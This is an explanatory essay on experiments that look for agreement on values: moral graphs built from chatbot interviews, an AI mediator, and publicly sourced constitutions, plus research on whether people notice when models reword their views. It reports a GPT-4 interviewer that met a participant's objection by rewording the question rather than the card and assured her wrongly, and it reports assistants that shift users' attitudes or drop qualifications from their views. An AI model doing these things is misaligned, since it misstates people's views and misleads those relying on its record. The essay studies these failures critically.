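# Experiments that look for agreement on wiser values: moral graphs, AI mediators and publicly written constitutions

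## What these experiments ask and what agreement in them could show

For decades, opinion surveys have recorded disagreement about abortion, immigration and many other moral and political questions. Between 2023 and 2026, several research teams instead asked people which of two values is wiser, which statement a whole group could endorse, or which rules an AI system should follow. Many participants who disagreed on the original issue agreed on the new question, and some of the researchers took this as a sign that human values are more alike than political disagreements suggest.

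The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, has made that case most boldly. *OpenAI x DFT*, its account of a 2023 trial with 500 Americans that OpenAI funded, suggests that disagreement about values is at least partly an illusion. On this view, people defend slogans and rules in public, but they usually have reasons for holding them, and those reasons clash less than the slogans do. The institute's example is the World Values Survey, whose researchers ask some 60,000 people around the world whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith. People disagree, but nobody asks them why, or what faith or science protects in their lives. The institute expects that their answers to those questions would have more in common.

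### Convergence as a claim that could fail

Convergence is the claim that people's values would come to agree if they reflected better, knew more or learned from one another. The best-known proposal that depends on it is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which says that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had grown up further in each other's company. Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it has a diamond in it. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to everyone's moral views, but only "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". By coherence he meant strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with no strong disagreement on the other side. This differs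 from a majority vote, since a firm, clear wish of 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled wish of 60%. Where future wishes are unpredictable, the AI should leave the options open, and if they are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. So the proposal needs some convergence, though not on everything. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and plainer statement of the idea, gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to end up as paperclips and still disagree about pizza toppings.

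Nobody can run that extrapolation today. *Position* (2026) objects that Yudkowsky's target requires solving the whole extrapolation problem first, and prefers to hold AI systems to a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. But a small part of the underlying claim can be tested now. Researchers can give people who disagree time to think, new facts or one another's reasons, and see whether their answers about values move closer together. If the convergence claim is right, the answers should do so, and should end up in roughly the same place no matter who words the question or supplies the reasons.

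Yudkowsky's own scale shows how small a part this is. He calls an extrapolation short-distance if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, and medium-distance if it would take extended education and argument. A participant in the institute's trial needed about fifteen minutes, and members of a British virtual assembly met for only three hours in all. Agreement in such sessions could support convergence at short distance, but a lack of agreement would tell us little about what years of argument might do. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, the institute's researchers Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) quote Yudkowsky's definition but propose taking a snapshot of what people care about now instead of having a machine simulate what they might come to want.

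### Four things that go by the name of agreement

Researchers in this field have used the word "agreement" for four different things. Two people may hold the same value, meaning that in similar choices they look to the same things and care about them for their own sake. They may judge the same value to be wiser than another, whether or not either of them lives by it. They may endorse the same text. Or they may consider a procedure fair and accept its result.

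People can agree about what is wiser, about a joint statement and about whether they were heard, and still hold different values. Suppose two sisters have to settle where their father should live now that he finds the stairs hard. Ruth goes by his safety, her sister by his independence. Both hear about a woman who used to think only of keeping her mother safe and who now starts by asking her mother which risks are worth running, and both say she has become wiser. Their aunt talks to each of them alone, then drafts a note saying that their father will stay in the house for now, with a stairlift and somebody visiting every day. Both sisters sign it, and both think the aunt gave them a proper hearing. Ruth still goes by his safety afterwards, and she and her sister still do not hold the same value.

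The published work also describes both agreement on a value and acceptance of a result because the process was fair. In the 2023 trial, Republicans and Democrats brought up somewhat different values in their interviews, but in many cases both judged the same third value wiser than their own. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, warn that people may endorse a group's statement because they see it as the outcome of a fair process, even if it does not entirely match their view. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, make a similar point about rules for an AI system. Following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, they argue that people who disagree on the principles may still be happy with the result if the procedure gave no party an arbitrary advantage. Yudkowsky's proposal also relies on agreement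 about procedure. Its description on Arbital compares this to two honest scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but can agree to let the experimental method decide.

Convergence is a claim about the values people hold. Endorsing a text or accepting a procedure is only weak evidence for it, since enemies can sign a treaty without sharing values. Judgements that one value is wiser than another are harder to classify. Ruth agreed that another value was wiser, but this did not change what she listens for at night. Yet Yudkowsky's definition refers to the people we wish we were, and a sincere judgement that another value is wiser comes close to a report of that wish. Such judgements are probably the closest thing these teams measured to what convergence is about, so much depends on whether they are sincere.

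### The three families of experiment

Three technical terms recur in all this work. A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes it as starting out by predicting the next word. Developers then train it further, or just instruct it, to conduct an interview or draft a summary. A Likert scale is a row of ordered answers, usually running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers turn these answers into a percentage by choosing a cut-off and counting every answer above it equally, however mild or strong. Klingefjord and colleagues used five steps and counted the top two as agreement. An online survey panel is a pool of people who have signed up with a company to answer questionnaires, normally for pay. Researchers call a sample from a panel representative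 when it matches the population on a few listed traits, which for the institute's trial were age, sex and political affiliation. The sample may still differ from the population in other ways, including how used its members are to filling in questionnaires.

In the 2023 moral-graph trial, which the 2024 paper describes in full, each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one was from the parent of a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework, and one was about the weapons that the January 6 rioters used. A chatbot built on OpenAI's model GPT-4 asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, then asked about the participant's own choices until it could write a values card, a short text listing what the person attends to when choosing by that value. The participant could ask for changes. The participant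 then read three transition stories, also written by GPT-4, each about a fictional person who leaves one value for another, and answered yes, no or not sure when asked whether that person had become wiser. The researchers used these votes to draw the moral graph, a network of cards in which arrows point to the card that voters judged wiser in a given context.

An AI mediator is a language model that reads each group member's opinion and writes a statement meant to win the whole group's endorsement. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built one called the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas. They tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, who worked in groups of about five and never talked to one another. On a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, each member had five minutes to write a private opinion, which averaged 65 words. The machine then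 wrote several group statements, and the members rated and ranked them. Everyone wrote a criticism of the winner, the machine produced revised versions, and after another ranking the members chose between the best early statement and the best revision. They knew that an algorithm had written the statements. They also rated their own position on each issue before and after the session, so the researchers could look for changes of mind. The team recruited a virtual assembly of 200 people to match the British population, and its members considered immigration and Brexit, among other subjects.

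A collectively sourced constitution is a list of principles for an AI system that researchers draw from statements the public wrote and voted on. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes an exercise that asked roughly 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project. The participants, who had all at least heard of generative AI, used a version of Polis, an online tool where people submit short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's. A typical statement was "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants were not interviewed or asked to tell a story. They had to vote 30 times before they could add a statement, and they voted 34 times on average, so most probably did little more than the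 minimum.

Only the moral-graph team asked people which value is wiser. *OpenAI x DFT* stresses that its researchers asked whether someone who moved to the new value "has become wiser", not whether participants liked that value more. The Habermas Machine experiments asked people whether they personally agreed with a statement, and the constitution exercise asked whether they agreed with a rule. High agreement in these other two kinds of experiment is therefore no direct evidence about wiser values, even if the headline figures look similar. It does bear on how much agreement a mediator, a choice of wording or a voting rule can produce among people whose values have not changed.

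### Telling convergence from a design effect

A design effect is agreement that comes from how researchers ask, word, select or count, rather than from what participants think. Convergence and a design effect can both produce a figure of 90%, so we can't tell from the figure alone which one produced it. All three teams published data from their studies, so anyone can do some of the checking without new participants by counting the votes again under another rule. The other checks require further experiments.

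Outside influence is not always a design effect. People reflect with the help of other people's words, and Yudkowsky deliberately included social interaction in his definition. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes all three researchers behind the moral-graph paper, distinguishes a change of values that the person would endorse on reflection from a drift under pressure or manipulation. It also describes the models of value that could make this distinction as still mostly theoretical. Experimenters can use a rougher test. A good reason should move people towards the wiser value and fail to move them away from it. If a method moves people equally well in both directions, its success is not evidence about the values.

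Seven tests would help to separate the two explanations.

1. Reverse the question. In the parenting case participants agreed that someone who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser. Ask a fresh group about the opposite move. If the judgement concerns the values, most should now say no. A second round of yes would point to acquiescence, the tendency to answer yes whatever the question says.
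2. Argue the other way. Voters read a story first, and the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to make the change in it look like a gain in wisdom. Another group should get an equally well-written story for the opposite change. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that it remains to find out how far a convincing story can sway people.
3. Use a different model or mediator. GPT-4 wrote the stories, and versions of an older DeepMind model, Chinchilla, produced the group statements. If groups reach much the same position with another model or with a human in the chair, the position probably came from the group. Tessler and colleagues did set their machine against human mediators, chiefly to see whose statements people preferred.
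4. Blind the paraphrases. A participant approves a values card at the end of a friendly conversation, when the chatbot has just presented the card as a summary of what the participant said. Put the card among several others, some from strangers and some with a detail altered, and let people pick out their own.
5. Apply the agreement to concrete cases. People can share a sentence and read it differently. One statement from the constitution exercise, which Klingefjord and colleagues cite as a poor example of a value, was "The AI should always do the right thing". Those who endorse the same value or rule should also choose alike between two actual replies to the girl considering an abortion.
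6. Recruit other populations. All the participants in these three studies lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and agreement among Americans may come from what Americans already share. Klingefjord and colleagues name Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates as places where their process has yet to prove itself.
7. Ask again after some weeks. Participants may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. That pull should weaken once the session is over, while a change that came from reflection ought to last better. The British assembly did meet over three weeks, but it took up new questions each time, so its sessions gave no later reading of the same opinion.

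Some of these tests matter more than others. If as many people say yes to a change as to its opposite, their answers give no information about either value, and the remaining tests hardly matter. If Americans agree and Nigerians do not, people might still converge within a culture, or everywhere if given more than fifteen minutes. Agreement that faded within a month would count against a lasting change of mind, though a defender of convergence could fairly reply that few people adopt a new way of choosing after one conversation.

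## How an interview turns an answer into a values card

In the moral-graph trial, a chatbot interviewed participants and turned their opinions into values cards, and participants voted only on the cards. A disagreement could reach the vote only if the interview preserved it, so it matters what the chatbot looked for and what it did with everything else.

### What counts as a value

Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Their example is picking a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend. The place has to be open, and you would like it to be somewhere the two of you can talk intimately. Both are criteria, but only the second is a value, because you cherish intimacy for its own sake and care about the opening hours only so that you can eat there.

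The team writes down a value by asking what a person pays attention to when making a choice. Each criterion the person attends to is an attentional policy. It is constitutive if the person sees attending to it as part of living well, and not just as a means to something else. The team's final definition of a value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. A values card lists these policies under a title and a one-sentence summary.

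Someone who chooses by the "Epistemic Humility" card attends to doubts about their own claim, the humility that comes with admitting what they don't know, the clarity of keeping facts apart from speculation, and the sense of purpose they feel when counter-evidence improves their beliefs. Many people would call this honesty, but they might also use that word for two other cards in the paper. Someone using "Honest Exchange" watches for ways the listener could misread them, and someone using "Embodied Authenticity" checks whether the words feel true in their own body. All three people would tick the same box in a survey, but by the team's definition they hold different values. Presenting the work in 2024, Klingefjord told the audience to ignore the title and summary, which the model generates, and look at the list of what the person attends to.

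In this respect the format makes agreement harder, because two people who share a card should have more in common than two people who share a word. But the format also excludes preferences, rules, goals and political positions, which don't count as values. The paper illustrates this with the abortion question. "Pro-choice" is a rule, and the corresponding value is encouraging the person to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. On the conservative side, the rule of following one's religious leader becomes the value of helping the person find people with more wisdom and life experience. The team drew both values from real participants. Few people on either side would object strongly to the other side's value, and neither value refers to the unborn child.

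### The trial and its interviewer

The team recruited its 500 Americans through Prolific, a survey panel. Half of them finished the whole process, including voting, within 15 minutes, so the interviews were short. The researchers picked the three scenarios (abortion, parenting and the January 6 weapons) because they expected them to divide people.

The chatbot first asked what ChatGPT should consider in its response, not whether abortion is wrong or what ChatGPT should tell the girl. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, this is because people will always disagree about exactly how a model should respond, but they agree much more about the slightly more abstract question of what it should consider. So some of the agreement comes from the choice of question.

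Suppose a participant in the parenting scenario replies, "Take the computer away." This is a rule, and the interviewer, a chatbot, has four ways to get from it to a value. It usually starts by asking what the participant pays attention to when making similar choices. It can also ask what underlying good the rule is meant to protect. If the participant has no answer, it can ask for a story from their own life, perhaps about a time when they were strict with a child and what they noticed then. If no story comes to mind, it can ask about someone they admire and what that person would pay attention to. The chatbot's instructions then require it to check that the policies it has collected, meaning the things the participant pays attention to, are constitutive and not just instrumental. A separate prompt turns these policies into a card.

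The interviewer handles slogans the same way. When a participant writes "Abortion is murder" or "Defund the Police", the interviewer asks about choices they have made themselves and what they paid attention to, without criticizing the slogan. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, the value behind "Her body, her choice" may be about acknowledging that people have to live with their decisions.

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants got as far as a card, including people who began with a slogan. But in a footnote in *OpenAI x DFT*, the institute concedes that a rule does not always have a value behind it, and that when it doesn't, the chatbot tends to find something else that really matters to the user. The 97% figure therefore shows that nearly everyone can name something they care about when an interviewer keeps asking, but not that this was their reason for the slogan.

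### Sharing a card with a stranger

The chatbot did not show participants their new card straight away. The software first compared it with a pool of existing cards, which was empty when the trial began. It used embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and it compared only the attentional policies. A language model then judged whether any nearby card expressed the same value. Its instructions set four conditions:

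- a person following one list would attend to exactly the same things as a person following the other;
- someone who had produced one card would feel that the other fully captured what they cared about;
- the two cards were about equally detailed;
- both people would regard any remaining difference as an oversight to correct.

If the model found a match, the participant saw the existing card from someone else's interview and said how well it represented what they cared about. If it found none, the new card joined the pool. The final graph had 85 cards for 500 people.

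When the team showed participants their merged cards, 95% felt that the cards represented them well. Two of the model's conditions are guesses about how people would react to a card, and this result is the only check on them. Strangers may share values at this level of detail, but the team never gave anyone a card it knew to be wrong, so we can't tell how many people would have accepted one. Experiments on whether people notice when a model rewords their view suggest that the number might not be small.

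Even after merging, people with a similar experience ended up with quite different values. The team found 60 abortion interviews in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. Those interviews led to 20 different cards, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in only 22% of the interviews.

Another result makes the cards look less specific. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants cards from the scenario they had chosen, mixed with cards from the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply. Participants picked 38.2% of the cards they saw from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the others. The researchers count this as a success because they want values that carry over to new situations. But they also present the cards as detailed guidance for particular contexts, and a card that applies equally well to a quarrel over homework and a decision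 about abortion can't contain much about abortion. The selection of cards may explain part of the result, since the software chose ones that resembled the participant's own, whichever scenario they came from.

### The participant who called abortion murder

The team published one interview in full, presenting it as a case where their method worked. A language model had rated the participant's opening message the most ideological of all the replies to the abortion question.

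The participant began: "Do what Jesus would want you to do. Don't do it." She added that life was sacred to God, that the baby felt pain and had a soul, and that the girl would be committing murder. The interviewer replied that she seemed to value life as sacred and to believe in acting on religious teachings, and asked for a personal story. She instead quoted the commandment against killing, and said that people in ancient times knew how to abort babies and God had made no exception for them. When the interviewer asked again, she said she had once thought she was pregnant. She was in college and already a Christian, and she would have had an abortion because she was "more concerned about myself".

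The chatbot asked what stood out when she looked back, and she said that she had matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. She remembered being scared and worried and not fully considering the outcome. Now she thought of how others would feel. The chatbot asked whether these things opened up new possibilities for her, and she said they would if she remembered to look to the Bible. It then asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident and more aligned with her values. She said yes to both, and the chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", with the summary "ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs."

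Her first reaction was "Yes exactly. As long as the person is a Christian." She explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep to their faith would violate her own. The chatbot answered that the card was specific to her and would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users, and asked whether she was satisfied with it as it was. She said no, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false god. The chatbot then asked whether the card fit if she considered only her own interactions with ChatGPT. "Yes but only with fellow Christians," she wrote. The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, and the interview ended.

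| What she told the interviewer | What is on the published card |
|---|---|
| The girl should not have an abortion, because it is murder | Nothing |
| The baby feels pain and has a soul | Nothing |
| Do what Jesus would want | Actions that align with the user's religious beliefs |
| The Bible has guidance for almost any circumstance | Situations where the user's beliefs guide decisions, with no mention of the Bible |
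| She had been scared and worried, and now thinks of how others would feel | Feelings of loyalty and blessing |
| She had not fully considered the outcome of her actions | Consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs |
| This applies only to fellow Christians | Nothing |

The card correctly recorded that the participant lets her faith guide her decisions, but the model introduced the words "loyalty" and "blessing". The condition she insisted on mattered. If the girl belonged to a church that leaves the decision to her conscience, a chatbot that followed the card would help her act on that teaching, even if she decided to have the abortion, which is the opposite of what the participant asked for in her first message.

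The chatbot's reassurance was also wrong. The institute's stated goal in *OpenAI x DFT* was a single model for Republicans, Democrats and people of other cultures, and the chatbot had opened the conversation by asking how ChatGPT should respond to questions like the girl's. Participants were supposed to be able to edit a card until it satisfied them, but when this one objected, the chatbot changed the question instead of the card.

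She also said in the interview that she had once been in nearly the girl's position, would have chosen an abortion, and now thought that fear had kept her from seeing past herself. No survey would have found this. A card about helping a frightened person look beyond the fear might have appealed to many pro-choice Americans, and it would have come from her own life. So the institute could be right that slogans rest on relatable values, even if this card is a poor example of one. This is also only one of some 500 interviews, and it is unclear how typical it is.

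### Shared values, or a dispute left out

Interviewers look behind slogans because people adopt political positions for very different reasons. In an example from Klingefjord and colleagues, someone who thinks that organisations should have flat hierarchies may want to hear out people with little power, or may think, like the economist Friedrich Hayek, that large hierarchies are inefficient. Other people take up a position because of peer pressure, or because they enjoy having a common cause. We can't infer the reason from the position alone. Edelman and colleagues make a similar point about methods that collect free text, as the constitution exercise did. Someone who types "Family Values" in a text box could be signalling membership of a group or using shorthand for a considered view about child welfare. An interviewer can at least ask, and may resolve a conflict between two people with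 opposed slogans by finding out that they care about much the same things.

Klingefjord and colleagues also argue that a value in this format is hard to fake, because only someone who has lived by it knows what to pay attention to. That argument would be stronger if participants wrote the lists themselves, but GPT-4 writes them and participants approve them. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long dialogue with a model, it is hard to tell what users would have said unprompted from suggestions they accepted. They say this about free-text methods, but it applies to these interviews too.

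On the rival reading, the interviews leave out the claims people disagree about, so participants agree because nothing contentious remains to vote on. Much of the support for this reading comes from the designers. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a post from before the trial, describes a limited definition of values "that allows us to sidestep ideological warfare" and an interview stage "designed to filter out collective goals". It also says the cards are worded in a way that makes it easier for people with different ideologies to embrace the same one. If a participant arrives with a "bad value" such as white supremacy, the interviewer is supposed to find a relatable motive, for instance "protecting my community". A civil rights campaigner could endorse that card too, but the two would still disagree about who belongs to the community, which was their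 whole dispute.

The institute says the filter is acceptable if most problems have solutions in which everybody wins. But a test of convergence is supposed to find out roughly whether that is true, and a trial that excludes the other problems beforehand can't show how common they are. In the same post, the institute acknowledges the danger that the chatbot might "lead the witness" and give people cards that don't represent their true position. According to *Our Tech*, a page on the institute's work, the chatbot double-checks that it isn't planting values in people's minds. In the published interview, the only visible check on the card was to ask the participant about it, and she objected.

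The definition of a value allowed a different outcome. Someone who believes that an embryo is a child will attend to that child when deciding about an abortion, and for the child's own sake. "The life that depends on this decision" would therefore qualify as a constitutive attentional policy, and a card with that line would have carried the dispute into the vote. The interviewer kept asking about the participant's feelings and her confidence, and those questions did more than the definition to remove the dispute. This helps in testing which reading is right, because an interviewer's questions are much easier to vary than a theory of value.

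### Evidence that would decide between them

One experiment would show each participant two cards, without saying where either came from, and ask which is closer to what they care about. For someone who begins with "Abortion is murder", one card would come from the interview and the other would keep the disputed claim. If most people chose the interview's milder card, the institute would have good grounds for saying that the slogan was never what mattered most to them. If most chose the other, the agreement came from leaving the claim out. People can make comparisons like this. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one from a standard questionnaire and one that a model had inferred from their chats, and 75% thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better.

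A second group could talk to an interviewer that follows up on the disputed claim and asks what it leads the participant to pay attention to. A reader of the team's online forum announcement, *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, asked what happens to the results if the process is changed in sensible-seeming ways. If two reasonable interviewers draw different values from similar people, the cards depend heavily on the interviewer. The interviewer might even change the values it is supposed to record. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes that effect with a chatbot instructed to shift people's judgements, though the institute's interviewer had no such instructions.

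The most telling evidence that a card contains what someone cares about would be that it helps predict what they would want in a particular case. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested something similar. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, with ten open questions and then three to five follow-ups that quoted their own words. The participants then answered 25 moral and social dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers from the transcripts. It scored 0.400, where 1 would be perfect, barely above the 0.392 it scored when it knew nothing about the person. Predicting that each person would give the most common answer among the other participants scored 0.407.

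The researchers then had another model review the 453 wrong predictions on the multiple-choice questions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that separated the person's choice from the alternatives. The transcript often contained related material, but this was typically a general disposition that was relevant to the dilemma without settling it. The follow-up questions did help show what people were like, raising GPT-5's success at guessing their self-reported personality type from 33% to 54%, but people's descriptions of themselves fitted several answers equally well.

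The comparison with values cards is imperfect. Su and colleagues had a small sample, and their interviewer asked about people's lives in general, while the institute's starts from one concrete question and asks about past choices. That is closer to what Su and colleagues recommend, although four fixed questions that partly followed this approach did not improve their predictions. The same test would be simple to run on values cards. A model would read a participant's card and predict which of two replies to the girl that participant prefers. Its predictions would need to be more accurate than always guessing the majority's preference, for both pro-life and pro-choice participants. If they were not, we would learn very little from a card that both sides share about how either side wants the girl answered.

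## Whether people notice when a model rewords their view

The 95% approval of matched values cards means less if people readily approve text that misstates their view. Psychologists were collecting evidence on this before chatbots were widely used.

### Choice blindness

Choice blindness is failing to notice that someone has swapped your choice for another. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). The researchers had lightly glued over the first page a slip of paper with some of the statements on it. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed the opposite statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government surveillance of email should be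 forbidden now saw their mark of agreement beside a statement that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

Participants missed slightly more than half of the reversals, even though the researchers gave credit to anyone who said afterwards that something had felt wrong. 69% accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and 53% argued for the opposite of what they had marked, as judged unanimously by three independent raters. People who described their moral opinions as strong did no better than the rest. Participants noticed more reversals on questions they had answered firmly, but they still missed almost a third when their answer had been at the end of the scale. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues tried a similar trick during a Swedish general election, using issues that divided the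 two main coalitions, and voters caught no more than 22% of the changes (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013).

But these counts don't distinguish participants who miss a swap from those who notice it and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two photographs, and in 8 of 30 rounds showed them the rejected photograph as their choice. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps. The researchers then explained the swapping, showed participants all the pairs and asked which had been swapped. Participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not objected to, and they rarely picked an unswapped pair. Their pupils had also widened at swapped pictures they said nothing about. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

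A photograph is probably easier to remember than the wording of an opinion, so reversed moral statements may still fool more people than this. For a values card, it hardly matters whether the participant overlooked a mistake or was too polite to mention it, because the researchers record an approval either way. The difference matters more when trying to fix the problem, because people who noticed an error can report it if someone tells them to expect errors and asks where they are.

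In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with text written by a model. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot replies and then had to justify their choice, but in 200 cases the page showed them the reply they had rejected. They did not object to 91% of these swaps. Some of their justifications still fitted the reply they had chosen, so some of them may have remembered it. They also had less at stake than someone reading a card about their own values.

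### What models change when they reword an opinion

Someone approving a values card knows that a model wrote it, so they have a reason to check it that people in choice-blindness experiments lack. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested people in roughly that position. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote a paragraph on three political proposals. A model then wrote its own version from the person's paragraph, their bullet points or just their rating of the proposal from 0 to 100. The researchers told the writers to edit this version until it reflected their opinion.

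The writers left the model's paragraph unedited 77% of the time. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those, one reason they gave was that it reflected their opinion better. About 10,000 readers, who did not know that AI was involved, then rated both versions. The model's paragraphs made the writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. Most writers had said they would not want to seem more extreme. When the researchers warned a new group about such effects, those writers edited no more often and liked the model's version about as much.

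The readers compared the model's paragraph with the writer's own, which may have stated the view poorly, so part of the difference could be a correction. Each writer had also given a numerical rating, and comparing it with the readers' impressions would show which paragraph came closer to the writer's view.

When rewording makes two opponents both sound more extreme, they look further apart, so it doesn't create agreement between them. To create agreement, a paraphrase has to remove what they disagree about, which it can do by dropping qualifications, substituting a more general value or putting everything in the same style.

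People may approve a rewording that drops a qualification from their view. Marta thinks doctors should tell dying patients the truth unless the patient has asked not to know. Owen thinks doctors should tell them even then. A model writes "Doctors should be honest with dying patients" for both, and both approve. The sentence leaves out patients who have asked not to know, the only case on which Marta and Owen disagree. The card from the published abortion interview lost the condition "only with fellow Christians" in the same way.

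Models often lose smaller qualifications. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers, and the models changed how certain the sentence sounded in 38% to 64% of cases. Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. When models paraphrased radiology reports repeatedly, the changes built up. One Claude model had raised the certainty in 20% of the texts after one round and in 40% after five. Instructions in the prompt reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The texts were scientific and medical, and a second model judged the certainty, though it matched the average human judgement better than a typical individual did. If models reword opinions in a similar way, the number of rewrites matters, and a values card goes through several between the participant's words and the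 finished list.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an opinion essay in which a student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A model asked to correct only the grammar deleted "perhaps" and added a claim the student had not made, that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

A model can reword a view as a more general value. Suppose Dev wants to keep a ban on fox hunting because of what the hounds do to the fox, and Carol wants to end it because of what foxes do to her lambs. The model writes the same values card for both, "Caring about the suffering of animals". The card is true of each of them, so neither has a reason to object, but it would not help anyone decide whether to keep the ban.

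None of these experiments tested this kind of change directly. The nearest result comes from Abdulhai and colleagues, who had 100 Americans write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, with or without access to a model. People who let the model write much of the essay were 69% more likely than those without access to produce one that took neither side. They found the essay less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with it as everyone else. They had chosen to rely on the model, so some may have had no firm opinion beforehand.

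When a model rewrites people's views in a common style, it can make their disagreements hard to notice. Suppose a pupil tells a teacher that his father drinks. Ines would say, "Shut up and let the boy talk." Paul would write down what the boy said, with the date, and take it to the head. A model gives Ines the card "Moments when a young person needs a safe and supportive response" and Paul the card "Steps that ensure a young person receives a safe and supportive response". The cards still differ in the words "moments" and "steps", but a tired reader could easily think they were the same.

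There is better evidence that models make different people's writing more alike. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, readers' ratings of the model-assisted paragraphs varied less than their ratings of the writers' own on 22 of 29 measures, partly because the model changed the weakest paragraphs most. Writers who had seemed unsure gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who had already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students' own revisions changed the meaning slightly and in many directions. The models' revisions changed it more and mostly in the same direction, even when the researchers asked for minimal edits. The models also cut pronouns by about half and replaced personal experience with more general argument, which is a problem if the aim is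 to learn what someone has lived by.

Abdulhai and colleagues measured these shifts with embeddings, which the moral-graph software also used to find cards that might match. A model's style alone could therefore have made two cards look alike at that stage, though a language model then decided whether they matched.

These changes are subtler than those reported in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026), which tested an early version of GPT-3 from 2021. The model's summaries could reverse a text's values, for example by presenting Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty. They better preserved the values in United Nations documents, whose wording many countries had already negotiated. Participants can catch a reversal of values more easily than a missing "perhaps".

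### Coming to hold the reworded view

A participant who accepts an inaccurate text may later come to agree with it. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people in one experiment and 232 in another to rate political statements on a tablet. The tablet then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Participants could change any answer, and they corrected about half of the moved ones. A week later, they rated the same statements again. For the moved answers they had accepted, 41% of the new ratings in the first experiment and 47% in the second were on the opposite side from the person's original position, compared with 12% and 17% for answers the tablet had not moved.

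People mostly accept changes to opinions they hold loosely, and those opinions might have drifted anyway. A fairer comparison includes all the moved answers, even the corrected ones, because the researchers chose at random which answers to move. After a week, the moved answers had shifted by about 5 and 7 points more than the others on a 100-point scale. The effect is modest, but it came from a single false record that only the participants themselves argued for. Their arguments seem to have mattered, because right after the session, accepted answers had shifted about 10 points more among people asked to explain them than among those who had only confirmed them.

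False feedback can also make people more moderate. In *Depolarizing American voters*, researchers used it to make participants see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least temporarily. A chatbot that gives someone a milder version of their view and then asks them to talk about it does something similar, though probably unintentionally.

Writing with a model can have this effect without any trick. A team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech ran two experiments with 2,582 people for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants wrote about questions such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote, while an assistant deliberately biased towards one side suggested how to continue their sentences. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's side. According to Digital Watch's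 *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, this happened to people of all political leanings, warnings did not prevent it, and the suggestions had a stronger effect than reading ready-made arguments. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that in earlier work with opinionated models, people were often unaware of the influence.

The institute's interviewer had no instructions to favour a side, so these results do not show that it changed anyone's mind. But if the same model leans slightly one way with everybody, people who started with different views will all move in that direction, which would look like convergence in surveys taken before and after.

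### The case for paraphrase

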